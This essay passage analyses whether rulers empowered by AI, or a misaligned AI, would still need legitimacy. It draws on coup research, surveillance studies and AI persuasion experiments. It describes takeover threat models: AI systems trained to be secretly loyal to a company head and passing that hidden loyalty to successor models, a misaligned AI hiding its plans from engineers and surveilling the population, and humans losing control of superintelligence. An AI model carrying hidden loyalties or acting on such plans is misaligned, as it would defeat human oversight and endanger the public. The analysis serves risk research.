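Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, adds revenge and sadism to the list. It argues that people willing to seize total power are probably more callous and self-obsessed than average, and that a human is more likely than an AI to hurt people just for the sake of hurting them. A torturer needs his victims alive but doesn't need them to do anything for him, so they can't protect themselves by going on strike.

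The essay also offers the hope that a ruler with secure power and more wealth than he could use would have less reason to do harm, since ruthless people often do it as a means to an end. That is plausible for a greedy ruler but less so for a suspicious one. Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals by 1930, and the worst of his purges came several years later.

### Doing without people who might refuse

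In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI much more capable than today's could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. Like Hume and Arendt, they start from the fact that even dictators need staff. Staff can refuse an order, report it to a newspaper or resign, but AI systems could replace them.

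One of their examples of a refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. If AI systems had held all three posts and obeyed only Nixon, the first would have carried out the order, and perhaps nobody outside the White House would have known that anyone could have objected.

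A leader could get such officials openly. In one hypothetical scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The president argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

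The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret. If AI systems that obeyed only him had replaced his researchers, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on when they designed their successors, which might eventually include the software in military drones. Buyers would test the drones, but if one company was far ahead, there might be nobody else with the skill to find the hidden loyalty.

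A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design weapons. In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its own research, invents years' worth of technology in months and builds a huge industry of robots and factories. When the government tries to break it up, the company's chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital.

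Antitrust cases often take years, so a company might grow too fast for them to restrain it. But a government that felt threatened would have quicker methods, such as freezing the company's bank accounts or cutting off its electricity. Until its factories could supply themselves, the company would rely on investors, customers and courts to enforce its contracts. Killing officials wouldn't automatically give the chief executive control of the army, the police or the officials' successors.

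All of these plans are most vulnerable before the machines are in place, because people still have to pay for the machines, build them and decide whom they will obey. Legitimacy can matter a great deal at this point. A president can ask for robots that obey him because most people accept that he commands the armed forces, while a stranger who made the same request would be refused. The president might use people's belief in his office to acquire an army that doesn't depend on it.

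His human allies would have a new reason to hesitate because, as Forethought points out, he could replace even his closest supporters with AI after the coup. In an ordinary dictatorship, a general can expect to keep the post he was promised partly because the dictator still needs generals. If the dictator will soon need none, that promise is much less reliable. A general who understood this might refuse to help, unless he thought the coup would succeed without him.

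The plans also assume that the AI does what the faction wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people can't use an AI to set up a dictatorship unless it is at least partly aligned with them.

### Guessing who will win

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some of them with very few soldiers. Forethought cites 150 in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981, though French troops restored Gabon's president within days. The rest of each country's army could easily have defeated so few soldiers, so it is hard to explain these coups as battles.

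*Seizing power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Officers in Ghana mostly told Singh that they wanted to end up on the winning side and keep their soldiers alive, and that their politics had little to do with their choice (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding and extremely dangerous to guess wrong. Singh rejects the idea that coups are like battles or like elections in which officers back the side they agree with.

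Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose a battalion commander prefers the government. Ending up on the winning side is worth 10 to him and ending up on the losing side is worth nothing. Supporting the government is worth another 2 to his conscience, whoever wins. If p is the chance that the coup will succeed, he joins it if

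10p > 10(1 − p) + 2, so p > 0.6

Suppose a commander will join a coup he dislikes if he thinks it has more than a 60 percent chance of success. That chance depends mostly on the other commanders, who are making the same calculation about him. With the same officers, weapons and opinions, the coup can succeed because they all expect it to succeed and join, or fail because they all expect it to fail and stay out.

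In *46*, an episode of an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025), Davidson explained how a tenth of an army can carry out a coup. The plotters seize important buildings and the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and stop those generals from denying it. Soldiers who prefer the old government hear no objection and assume that everyone else has accepted the new one. Sometimes the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent.

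The same process can defeat a stronger side. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Orbach describes how Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament building and soon gave up.

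Singh also found that senior officers succeeded more often than junior ones, and that ideology, civilians and street protests rarely mattered much. According to Australian Outlook's summary of his view, a coup depends on seeming inevitable rather than on brute force or popularity. If this is right, legitimacy might seem irrelevant to seizing power.

The historian Danny Orbach thinks Singh goes too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out everything before 1950. Orbach's best counterexample is from Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre and assassinated several leaders. Some senior generals sympathised with the rebels, and undecided officers had begun to think the rebels might win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial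 Guard himself if the generals didn't act. The revolt collapsed within three days.

Orbach concludes that ideology decided the outcome, but this doesn't really contradict Singh. Officers knew that almost every other officer would obey the emperor, so once he gave his order, they knew who was going to win. Even an officer who doubted that the emperor was divine had good reason to change sides. Legitimacy can therefore decide a coup through people who don't believe in it, as long as they think others do. Hume's tyrant similarly depended on his guards' guesses about one another.

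The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 faced a similar problem. Both they and their opponents thought that ordinary soldiers would follow only Hitler while he lived. Once it became clear that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that the army was behind them.

The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey also suggests that plotters now find it harder to control what people expect. The plotters captured a major television station and announced that they had taken over, but President Erdoğan addressed the country by mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

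### When the forces are machines

An army of machines that all obeyed one person would have no coordination problem. Each machine would follow orders whatever the others were likely to do, even if there were rumours of desertions. Their commander could seize the capital without convincing any soldier that he was going to win.

But a faction might control only some of the machines. Davidson told Filan that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Developers might consider inaction the cautious choice because it would stop robots from shooting people when the law was unclear, but it would also let whoever moved first take the capital. Suppose a country has 1,000 robot units and 100 are secretly loyal to a plotter. If only a fifth of the other 900 have orders to defend parliament, they outnumber his force 180 to 100.

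Human soldiers decide what to do as a crisis unfolds, but robots might follow rules written years earlier. Part of the struggle over a coup would therefore be over how those rules are written and tested. If the rules told robots to obey the lawful president, a plotter would have to get them to accept him as the lawful president. Forethought suggests that he could use an AI adviser to search for a legal loophole that human soldiers would never have taken seriously. Robots might also have less information than soldiers about events in the country, which would make them easier to fool with false reports.

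Robot soldiers could make a divided country more dangerous. In Singh's account, coups often end with little bloodshed because officers don't want to kill their fellow soldiers, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. Robots wouldn't have this reluctance unless someone built it into them. If two generals each had robots that would fight until all were destroyed, a coup might look more like a battle, which Singh says it isn't. The generals could still call off the fighting, but they would have less reason to worry that their own troops would desert.

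Governments could preserve some of the old uncertainty about who would join a coup. Forethought suggests giving many lower-ranking officers command of small groups of robots, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups. A plotter would then still have to win over human officers, each of whom would wonder what the others would do. A more speculative suggestion is to ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. This would keep people in the job where their refusals have most often saved protesters. However, a government at war might see either rule as dispensable, and a president planning to seize power would try to get rid of both.

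### Taking a country and keeping it

In March 1920, troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, occupied the government district of Berlin. The regular army wouldn't fire on them, so they met almost no resistance. But Kapp couldn't govern. Many civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city's electricity, water and trains. He gave up after four days.

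Kapp had enough soldiers to take Berlin as long as the rest of the army did nothing. To keep it, he needed clerks, bankers and electricians to come to work. If AI systems had done the clerks' work and robots had run the power stations, the strike would have hurt him much less. He would still have had to deal with the rest of Germany, but he could have waited longer for it to give in.

Davidson told Filan about soldiers in Ghana who took power and later handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. He thinks powerful AI would change this, because rulers could replace the people who no longer wanted to cooperate. Whether they would want to depends on why they took power. A general who did it to win the nation's gratitude would fail if he replaced its people with robots.

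Elected leaders often take a slower route, removing the limits on their power one at a time. They fill the courts and the legislature with supporters and change the law to strengthen their office. Political scientists call the result an executive coup. Davidson considers this a more realistic threat in established democracies than a military coup, and Venezuela is his clearest example.

Hugo Chávez was elected president of Venezuela in 1998. In April 2002, military officers arrested him and installed a businessman, who immediately dissolved the elected legislature and the supreme court. Many officers had not agreed to that, and large crowds demanded Chávez's return. Loyal troops brought him back within two days. Being the elected president probably helped to save him, since it made him the obvious person for both the crowds and the officers to support.

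The government later relied less on elections and more on the army. In July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets showing that Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, had lost the presidential election heavily. The army stood by Maduro, and he stayed in office until American forces captured him in January 2026. So legitimacy had helped Chávez keep power in 2002, but Maduro kept it for over a year with very little legitimacy while armed men continued to obey him. Machines could make it easier for a government to start ruling this way and harder for anyone to reverse it.

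Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a faction controlling an extremely capable AI could use it to take power covertly, or to manipulate a population into accepting its members as leaders. If it took power covertly, judges and ministers would go on issuing orders, and people would obey because they believed in the courts and the government. The faction would still need legitimacy, but it would rely on the legitimacy of those institutions.

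An ordinary dictator eventually dies, and the struggle over who comes next often gives people another chance to change how they are ruled. Forethought warns that a coup leader with AI might avoid that struggle too, by leaving behind systems that kept pursuing his goals. He would then not need anyone to accept an heir. But he would have to trust the systems to keep following his wishes for decades after he could no longer correct them.

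### A country with a large lead

The faction could also be an entire government that wanted power over other countries. One reason to doubt that AI would give it general dominance is that most wars are limited in Mack's sense, so governments commit only part of their strength to them. America had better technology than the Taliban and an economy about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and it spent roughly $2 trillion on the war, but the Taliban still outlasted it.

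This argument works well for a modest lead in AI. It is weaker if a government has cheap robot soldiers, which would remove much of the pressure at home to withdraw and let it occupy a country for decades. But a longer occupation still wouldn't make Afghans loyal to a government the occupier had chosen for them.

A very large lead could also let a government take by force what it now has to get by agreement. No nuclear power can safely disarm another today, so they negotiate over each other's weapons. If AI helped one country find all of a rival's submarines and missile launchers and destroy them at once, that country would no longer need the rival's consent. But the attack would have to be almost perfect, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation. If the rival had 200 warheads and the attack destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining two could still destroy two cities.

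Forethought compares such a lead to Britain's in the industrial revolution, which helped it conquer much of the world. But even that lead was enough for some of Britain's aims and not others. In 1842, British warships and steamers went up the Yangtze and threatened Nanjing. The Chinese government gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay a large sum in silver. In January of the same year, a British force that had been propping up an unpopular king in Kabul tried to retreat through the mountains. Almost all of its roughly 16,000 soldiers and camp followers died of cold or were killed or captured by Afghans. A second British army returned that autumn, blew up the city's main bazaar and left.

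Britain could destroy the bazaar in Kabul, but it couldn't keep its chosen king on the Afghan throne. Its success in China suggests that a large lead can help with more than destruction. Britain wanted a limited set of concessions, and China had a government that could grant them. A country with superintelligent AI might likewise get ports, mines or a ban on rival AI projects from governments that still controlled their own people.

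Forethought adds that British industrial power belonged to thousands of firms and needed many thousands of workers, while a few leaders might control an AI-run industry. If those leaders had seized power in the country with the most advanced AI, they might extend their control to the rest of the world. They would only have to keep foreign governments weak to stop them from becoming a threat, but if they tried to make several billion foreigners adopt their religion, they would face Britain's problem in Kabul almost everywhere at once.

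They might also need other countries for some time. As long as advanced chips required Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, a government that attacked all its neighbours would risk its own supply of them.

### One country, two possible rulers

The source of a faction's income can matter as much as what it wants. Suppose two factions each take over a similar country, where people would pay 30 coins a year in tax if everyone worked and paid in full. Each faction spends 20 a year on its forces and administration. The tax faction has only 5 a year from other sources, while the robot faction earns 60 from automated mines and factories. If c is the fraction of the tax that people actually pay, each faction has this much left at the end of the year:

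- **Tax faction:** 5 + 30c − 20
- **Robot faction:** 60 + 30c − 20

Suppose people pay 90 percent of the tax they owe if they think the faction is entitled to rule, 60 percent if they obey only out of fear, and nothing in a complete strike.

| What people do | Tax faction has left | Robot faction has left |
|---|---|---|
| Accept its right to rule | 12 | 67 |
| Obey out of fear | 3 | 58 |
| Stop working and paying | −15 | 40 |

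Legitimacy brings each faction the same 9 coins. That is three quarters of what the tax faction has left in the best case, but only about 13 percent for the robot faction. A tax faction that ruled by fear would have nothing left if a sixth of the people still paying stopped. The robot faction could survive a complete strike indefinitely, as long as its machines needed no help from the strikers.

The robot faction still has a reason to want legitimacy. If people would accept either faction in return for independent courts that cost 6 coins a year, both factions would be 3 coins better off for agreeing. But the robot faction's automated income lets its leader give up those 3 coins if he would rather not answer to a judge. The tax faction's leader might dislike judges just as much, but he would be taking a serious risk by refusing.

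The totals don't show how much some people matter. If 500 engineers kept the electricity running and nobody could replace them, the tax faction would have to keep them content even if it terrified everyone else. It might do this with high pay and good apartments rather than by convincing them that it had a right to rule. The robot faction could have the same problem with the technicians who repaired its machines.

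Cheaper guards would also make the tax faction less dependent on its people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If forces and administration cost 20 coins a year, the tax faction needs half of the tax to break even. If robots cut those costs to 10, it would need only a sixth, so a ruler could become harder to overthrow even without owning automated factories.

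The robot faction's income would be less secure if it came from selling metal and machines abroad. Suppose foreign governments refused to recognise the faction and their companies stopped buying from it, cutting its income from 60 coins to 15. If people at home kept obeying out of fear, the faction would still have 13 coins left at the end of the year. If they went on strike instead, it would be 5 coins short, so the boycott would give people back the leverage they had lost to the robots.

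## Can AI secure obedience without legitimacy?

The robot faction could survive a strike, but might never face one. If a ruler finds and arrests the people who would organise a strike, most of the others may keep working, whatever they think of his right to rule. He could also persuade people that he has this right, or make them depend on his money. Rulers used all these methods long before computers, and AI could make each of them easier to use.

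### Watching and punishing

A threat works if people expect punishment for disobeying and safety for obeying. Suppose someone gains g by disobeying, and the penalty is F. Let p be the chance that the ruler punishes a person who disobeys, and q the chance that he wrongly punishes a person who obeys. Disobeying is then worth g − pF and obeying is worth −qF, so someone who cares only about the consequences will obey if

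(p − q)F > g

Suppose a person gains 100 by disobeying, and the police catch 5 percent of offenders and wrongly punish 1 percent of everyone else. The penalty must exceed 2,500 to deter disobedience. If better monitoring lets the police catch 90 percent of offenders, with the same rate of wrongful punishment, a penalty of about 113 is enough. A ruler who sees nearly everything can therefore use fines where another would need labour camps. People who think he is entitled to rule might obey under a smaller penalty, but he can secure obedience without that belief.

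False alarms remain a problem. If 1,000 of a million people are dissidents, the improved system punishes 900 of them and 9,990 innocent people. It still deters disobedience, because disobeying is far riskier than obeying, but it gives about eleven innocent people a new grievance for every dissident it catches.

Earlier police states needed enormous staffs to collect information. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or roughly one person in sixty, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. Even so, it could follow only a small part of what people said. Listening to one person around the clock takes four people working forty-hour weeks, so listening to everyone would have taken several times the country's population. Software that transcribes and analyzes conversations removes this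 limit, given enough computing power.

A ruler may also know who has disobeyed but be unable to punish them all. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The police couldn't arrest them all, and they didn't open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. If a city has room for 1,000 prisoners, each marcher has a 50 percent chance of going to prison when 2,000 people march, but only about a 1.4 percent chance when 70,000 do. Automated penalties aren't limited by prison space. China already stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane tickets, and a computer can block 70,000 bank accounts almost as easily as one.

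### What digital surveillance did in China

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that dictators usually can't identify their most determined opponents, because people hide their opinions when they fear punishment. Dictators therefore spend money on schools, clinics and welfare to keep moderate critics content, so that the radicals have too few people to march with. If surveillance can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, so Xu expected better information to lead to more arrests and less public spending. Other scholars had suggested that governments might use what they learned online to give people more of what they wanted.

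He tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that connects population databases with identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner buys a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerts police in the petitioner's home area, who send officers to stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, while some 280 finished later. Xu found that public security spending rose 11.6 percent more in counties whose prefectures finished early, or 3.6 percent more on a more cautious estimate, while their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. He then looked at 660 counties and city districts that tried out a network of street cameras. The number of political prisoners there nearly doubled relative to other counties, though from a low base, since the average was 0.13 recorded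 prisoners per county each year.

Some of the extra security spending may simply have paid for running the system, and any count of political prisoners in China is incomplete. The difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined whether facial recognition prevents unrest. Police buy more of it after protests, so the places with the most AI are often the most troubled, and a simple comparison between places would mislead. To get around this, they used local weather, which affects whether people also come out locally when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether favourable weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI than elsewhere. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT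 study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So AI replaced some staff, but people still had to interpret the results and make the arrests.

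The estimate for AI alone is only marginally significant in some versions, and news reports may miss protests that the government censors. Beraja and colleagues also don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Taken with Xu's results, the study is decent evidence that digital surveillance makes unrest less likely, but it doesn't show that a government could rely on surveillance alone.

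Surveillance may also make soldiers and officials less likely to change sides, according to the United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021). If police arrest the organisers before a march, soldiers never have to decide whether to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives.

People might accept digital surveillance more easily than informers. Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022) describes a talk in which Xu presented experiments, a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Both digital and in-person surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics, but he argued that digital surveillance is less intrusive and can therefore expand with little resistance. People who discover an informer, often a friend or colleague, feel betrayed in a way they wouldn't by a camera.

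### Could an AI afford to watch everyone?

People who study AI takeover have argued about whether an AI that had just seized power could monitor the whole population. If it couldn't, it might decide to kill people instead. Even a superintelligence can't be certain that billions of people won't find a weakness in its software, and people sometimes escape from prisons. But if AIs smarter than people watched everyone all the time, it would be very hard to discuss an attack, let alone prepare one, without their noticing.

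The main objection is that it might not have enough computers at first. One rough estimate starts with an AI that can process 10 quadrillion tokens, or fragments of words, in six months. Six months has 259,200 minutes, so for 8 billion people the AI would have

10,000,000,000,000,000 / (8,000,000,000 × 259,200) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute

That is about four words. People speak around 16,000 words a day, or 11 a minute averaged over day and night, so the AI couldn't read everything they said even if it did nothing else.

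But it wouldn't have to watch everyone equally closely. If it watched only the most dangerous tenth of the population, it would have about 50 tokens a minute for each person. It could also use simpler programs to pick out suspicious conversations, as the Golden Shield does with keywords. The estimate may already be too low. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, which is nearly 8 quadrillion in six months, although much of that work presumably went to fairly small models.

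The physical side of surveillance may be harder. Two people can leave their phones at home and talk in a field, and an alert is useless if nobody can get there in time. An AI with its own factories could build more computers, sensors and robots, so surveillance would be hardest in the first months, when the AI would also be most vulnerable. During those months it might want to keep some police forces working, and it would need their officers to obey.

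### Manufactured belief

A ruler who can change what people believe may not need to watch them so closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) tested how good AI is at changing people's beliefs in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

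The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the experts. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours each on average.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
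| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Making the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater did close it. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. So its advantage probably came mostly from how much information it could supply, whether or not the information was true. People could barely tell which persuaders made more false claims.

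In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent. Persuasion can therefore change what people do, at least when it costs them less than a pound.

But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

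A ruler could repeat the conversations every week and censor opposing arguments, which might slow the decline, but nobody has tested this. The AI in the experiments also had advantages he would lack, because the participants had volunteered, were being paid, and had no reason to distrust whoever was writing to them. Someone whose brother is in prison for criticising the government may not want to spend 14 minutes talking to its AI. The experiments also covered ordinary policies, and it is probably harder to convince people that a government they hate has a right to rule them.

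If an AI did convince people that it had the right to rule, it would have legitimacy, even if it had lied to them. A soldier who has been fooled may fight as hard as one who hasn't. Persuasion of this kind is therefore another way for the AI to get the legitimacy it still needs.

This still makes a large difference to how he governs. The two factions in the earlier example could win acceptance by setting up independent courts that cost 6 coins a year. If an AI could produce the same acceptance for 1 coin, neither faction would have a selfish reason to set up courts. Legitimacy has protected people partly because rulers had to earn it, for example by holding elections or keeping the roads safe. A ruler who could manufacture belief in his legitimacy might be obeyed without doing any of this. But that belief could collapse if people discovered the deception, especially if he had neglected everything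 else that made them put up with him.

Other manufactured beliefs do replace legitimacy. An AI could convince people that resistance is hopeless, that their neighbours support the government, or that rebelling would ruin them. People might then obey a ruler they considered illegitimate. Such beliefs may be easier to create than loyalty, because they are about facts people can't easily check.

### Paying for obedience

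After the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, Saddam Hussein's government distributed monthly food rations to almost everyone. By 2003, about 60 percent of Iraqis relied on them for most of their food. A family that hated the government still had a strong reason not to lose its ration card. We can't tell how much this helped Saddam, because he also had a brutal secret police. But such dependence doesn't require people to believe that the ruler has a right to rule.

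AI could make many more people depend on their ruler for income. If machines did most of the work, people without property might have no other source of money. They also couldn't go on strike, because they would have little work to withhold. The ruler could stop a single family's payments within seconds if he could see what the family had done. If he paid everyone regardless of their behaviour, people might be more content, but they wouldn't risk their income by disobeying.

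Xu points out that buying off determined opponents individually is expensive and unreliable. They may take the money and still organise a protest later, and the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed. A ruler who no longer needed people's work would pay them only to stay quiet, so he might stop once surveillance could keep them quiet for less.

Xu's evidence fits this worry, since welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with better surveillance. But his theory excludes states funded by oil or similar income, and a ruler with automated factories would be more like one of those. A rich enough ruler can afford both public spending and repression. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia banned demonstrations and announced about $130 billion of new spending, much of it on housing and jobs.

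### Obeying and trying

On American cotton plantations, overseers weighed each slave's cotton at the end of the day and often whipped those who had picked too little. This cruelty was effective because the scales measured nearly everything the owner wanted. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that owners relied on pain for this kind of work, where effort mattered most and was easy to see. For work that required care, such as running a business or practising a craft, they relied more on rewards, including the chance to buy freedom. A frightened craftsman can easily ruin something valuable and make it look like an accident.

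Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", following every regulation exactly and doing nothing more. Trains run late and mail piles up, though nobody has disobeyed. Monitoring can show that an engineer inspected a turbine at nine o'clock, but it is much worse at showing whether she thought hard about a faint new noise, or whether she would have mentioned it to an employer she liked.

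Honest reporting is especially hard to enforce because the ruler relies on the reports to find out what is true. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to announce enormous harvests, partly because they were afraid to admit to small ones. The government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million. It took too much grain from the villages, and tens of millions of people starved. Harsher punishment would probably have made the reports less accurate.

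AI could remove some of this difficulty. It can estimate the size of a harvest from satellite images, without relying on anyone's report, and compare a factory's reports with its electricity use. An AI that understood a job well enough could also break it into small steps and check each one. Lee's workers with cameras and earpieces would then need less judgement and be easier to catch slacking. But an AI that doesn't know how to do a job can't easily tell whether someone else is doing it badly on purpose.

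Coerced people have sometimes done creative work. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber, the Tu-2, in a prison workshop after his arrest in 1937. But the government fed prisoners in these workshops better than those in the camps and offered them hope of release. Many of them also wanted their country to be able to defend itself. Fear was probably only part of the reason they did good work.

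Some evidence also suggests that living under surveillance makes people less enterprising. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties with different densities of Stasi informers, including counties on either side of administrative borders. Those with more informers had lower trust, lower incomes and less self-employment after German reunification. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per person in the 1990s and 2000s. These results all come from the years after the Stasi had gone, so they don't show how hard people worked while it was watching them. Cameras might also damage trust less than informers did.

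Repressive governments can still get innovation by paying for it. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial-recognition firms produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, in the two years after their first police contract in a troubled area. The engineers had to be willing to do the work, but profit and good salaries could persuade them, whatever they thought of the government.

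A ruler who wants only public order and a fixed delivery of grain may be able to manage with surveillance and punishment, but one who wants good engineering, new ideas or honest warnings needs people who are willing to provide them. Belief in his right to rule is one source of that willingness and may require the fewest resources. Money, professional pride and fear of a common enemy can also supply it. Whether rule, unlike destruction, needs legitimacy therefore depends heavily on what the ruler wants from people and whether he can check that he is getting it.

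### What each actor would still need

A misaligned AI would be most vulnerable to half-hearted work while it still needed people to make its chips. Chipmaking takes thousands of steps, so an engineer could spoil a batch without leaving much evidence. The AI would have good reason to pay her generously and hide its plans from her, as long as she would otherwise resist. Once its own machines could make the chips, it would only need people not to attack it. Surveillance is much better at preventing attacks than at securing good work, though it would have to detect a few people plotting in secret as well as crowds in the street.

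A human faction may want more from people for longer, but some of what it wants is easy to observe. For example, it can make officials attend rallies, keep shops open and stop newspapers from printing criticism. AI might also help the faction avoid some of the misjudgements that have led strong states into wars they later abandoned.

Belief remains harder to control. Japan banned Christianity in 1614, and in some areas officials made people tread on Christian images every year to prove they had given it up. Many trod on the images and went on praying at home. When a French priest opened a church in Nagasaki in 1865, villagers came to tell him they shared his faith, and thousands more later came forward. Microphones in every house might have caught them praying aloud, but they could have prayed silently.

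A faction trying to stamp out a religion could therefore use AI to get much further than the Japanese officials did, if it only needed believers to stay silent. If it wanted sincere converts, it would have to persuade people, and it would have trouble finding out whether it had succeeded, because everyone it asked would have a reason to claim they had converted.

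## Would the AI systems themselves have to cooperate?

A ruler who replaces his soldiers and clerks with AI no longer has to worry about their loyalty, but he still needs the machines to follow his orders, much as Hume's tyrant needed the good opinion of his guards. The robot faction in the earlier example could survive a general strike by its people, but not if the machines that run its mines, guard its palace and keep its accounts stopped obeying.

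Machines might also fail the ruler all at once. Suppose he orders an attack on parliament, and each of his 1,000 officers has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. About 50 will refuse, and he can replace them. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one AI model are in command, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model's training makes it refuse such an order. Then there is a 95 percent chance that none of the copies refuse and a 5 percent chance that they all do. Real copies would behave less uniformly, because they would receive different information. The ruler could buy several different models, but then he would have to guess which of them would obey him, as plotters now have to guess about officers.

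### Who would be in charge?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks a ruler would lose control of a superintelligence even if the AI never openly refused an order. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says people control an AI only if they can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and switch it off in an emergency. He expects people to lose any struggle over these powers, because the AI would be faster and better at strategy.

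He also argues that people would lose control even of an AI that wanted to help them. He imagines a chief executive who runs at one fiftieth of the speed of her growing company. While she sits through a one-hour meeting, two days pass for her staff. If she takes a week off, they work for almost a year without her. However loyal they are, they have to make nearly all the decisions themselves. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, calls this analogy helpful.

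Competition would push people to hand over these decisions. In the earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks what will happen to warfare when generals must defer to AI or lose their advantage to the enemy. Navies already face a small version of this problem. Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor's order. The crew can switch the guns off, but may have only seconds to decide about a particular missile.

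Aguirre concludes that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of granting it, so whoever built it first would not control it for long. Something similar happened to the Merovingian kings of the Franks. By the late seventh century, their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, were running the government. In 751 one mayor, Pippin, took the throne with the pope's approval. But the mayors had kept the kings for generations because other nobles respected the royal family. When Pippin and his brother faced revolts in 743, they even installed a new king after six years without one. An AI might likewise keep a dictator in office as long as it needed people who would obey him but not a machine.

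Aguirre's distinction between control and alignment matters for a faction. If the AI's goals reliably matched the dictator's, he could lose control in Aguirre's sense and still get the country he wanted. If they didn't, he might not dare use his off switch, because that would also shut down his army and power stations. Aguirre accepts that people could in theory build a controllable superintelligence by proving mathematically how its parts would behave and expanding its abilities slowly, but he thinks companies would have to reverse nearly everything about how they now work.

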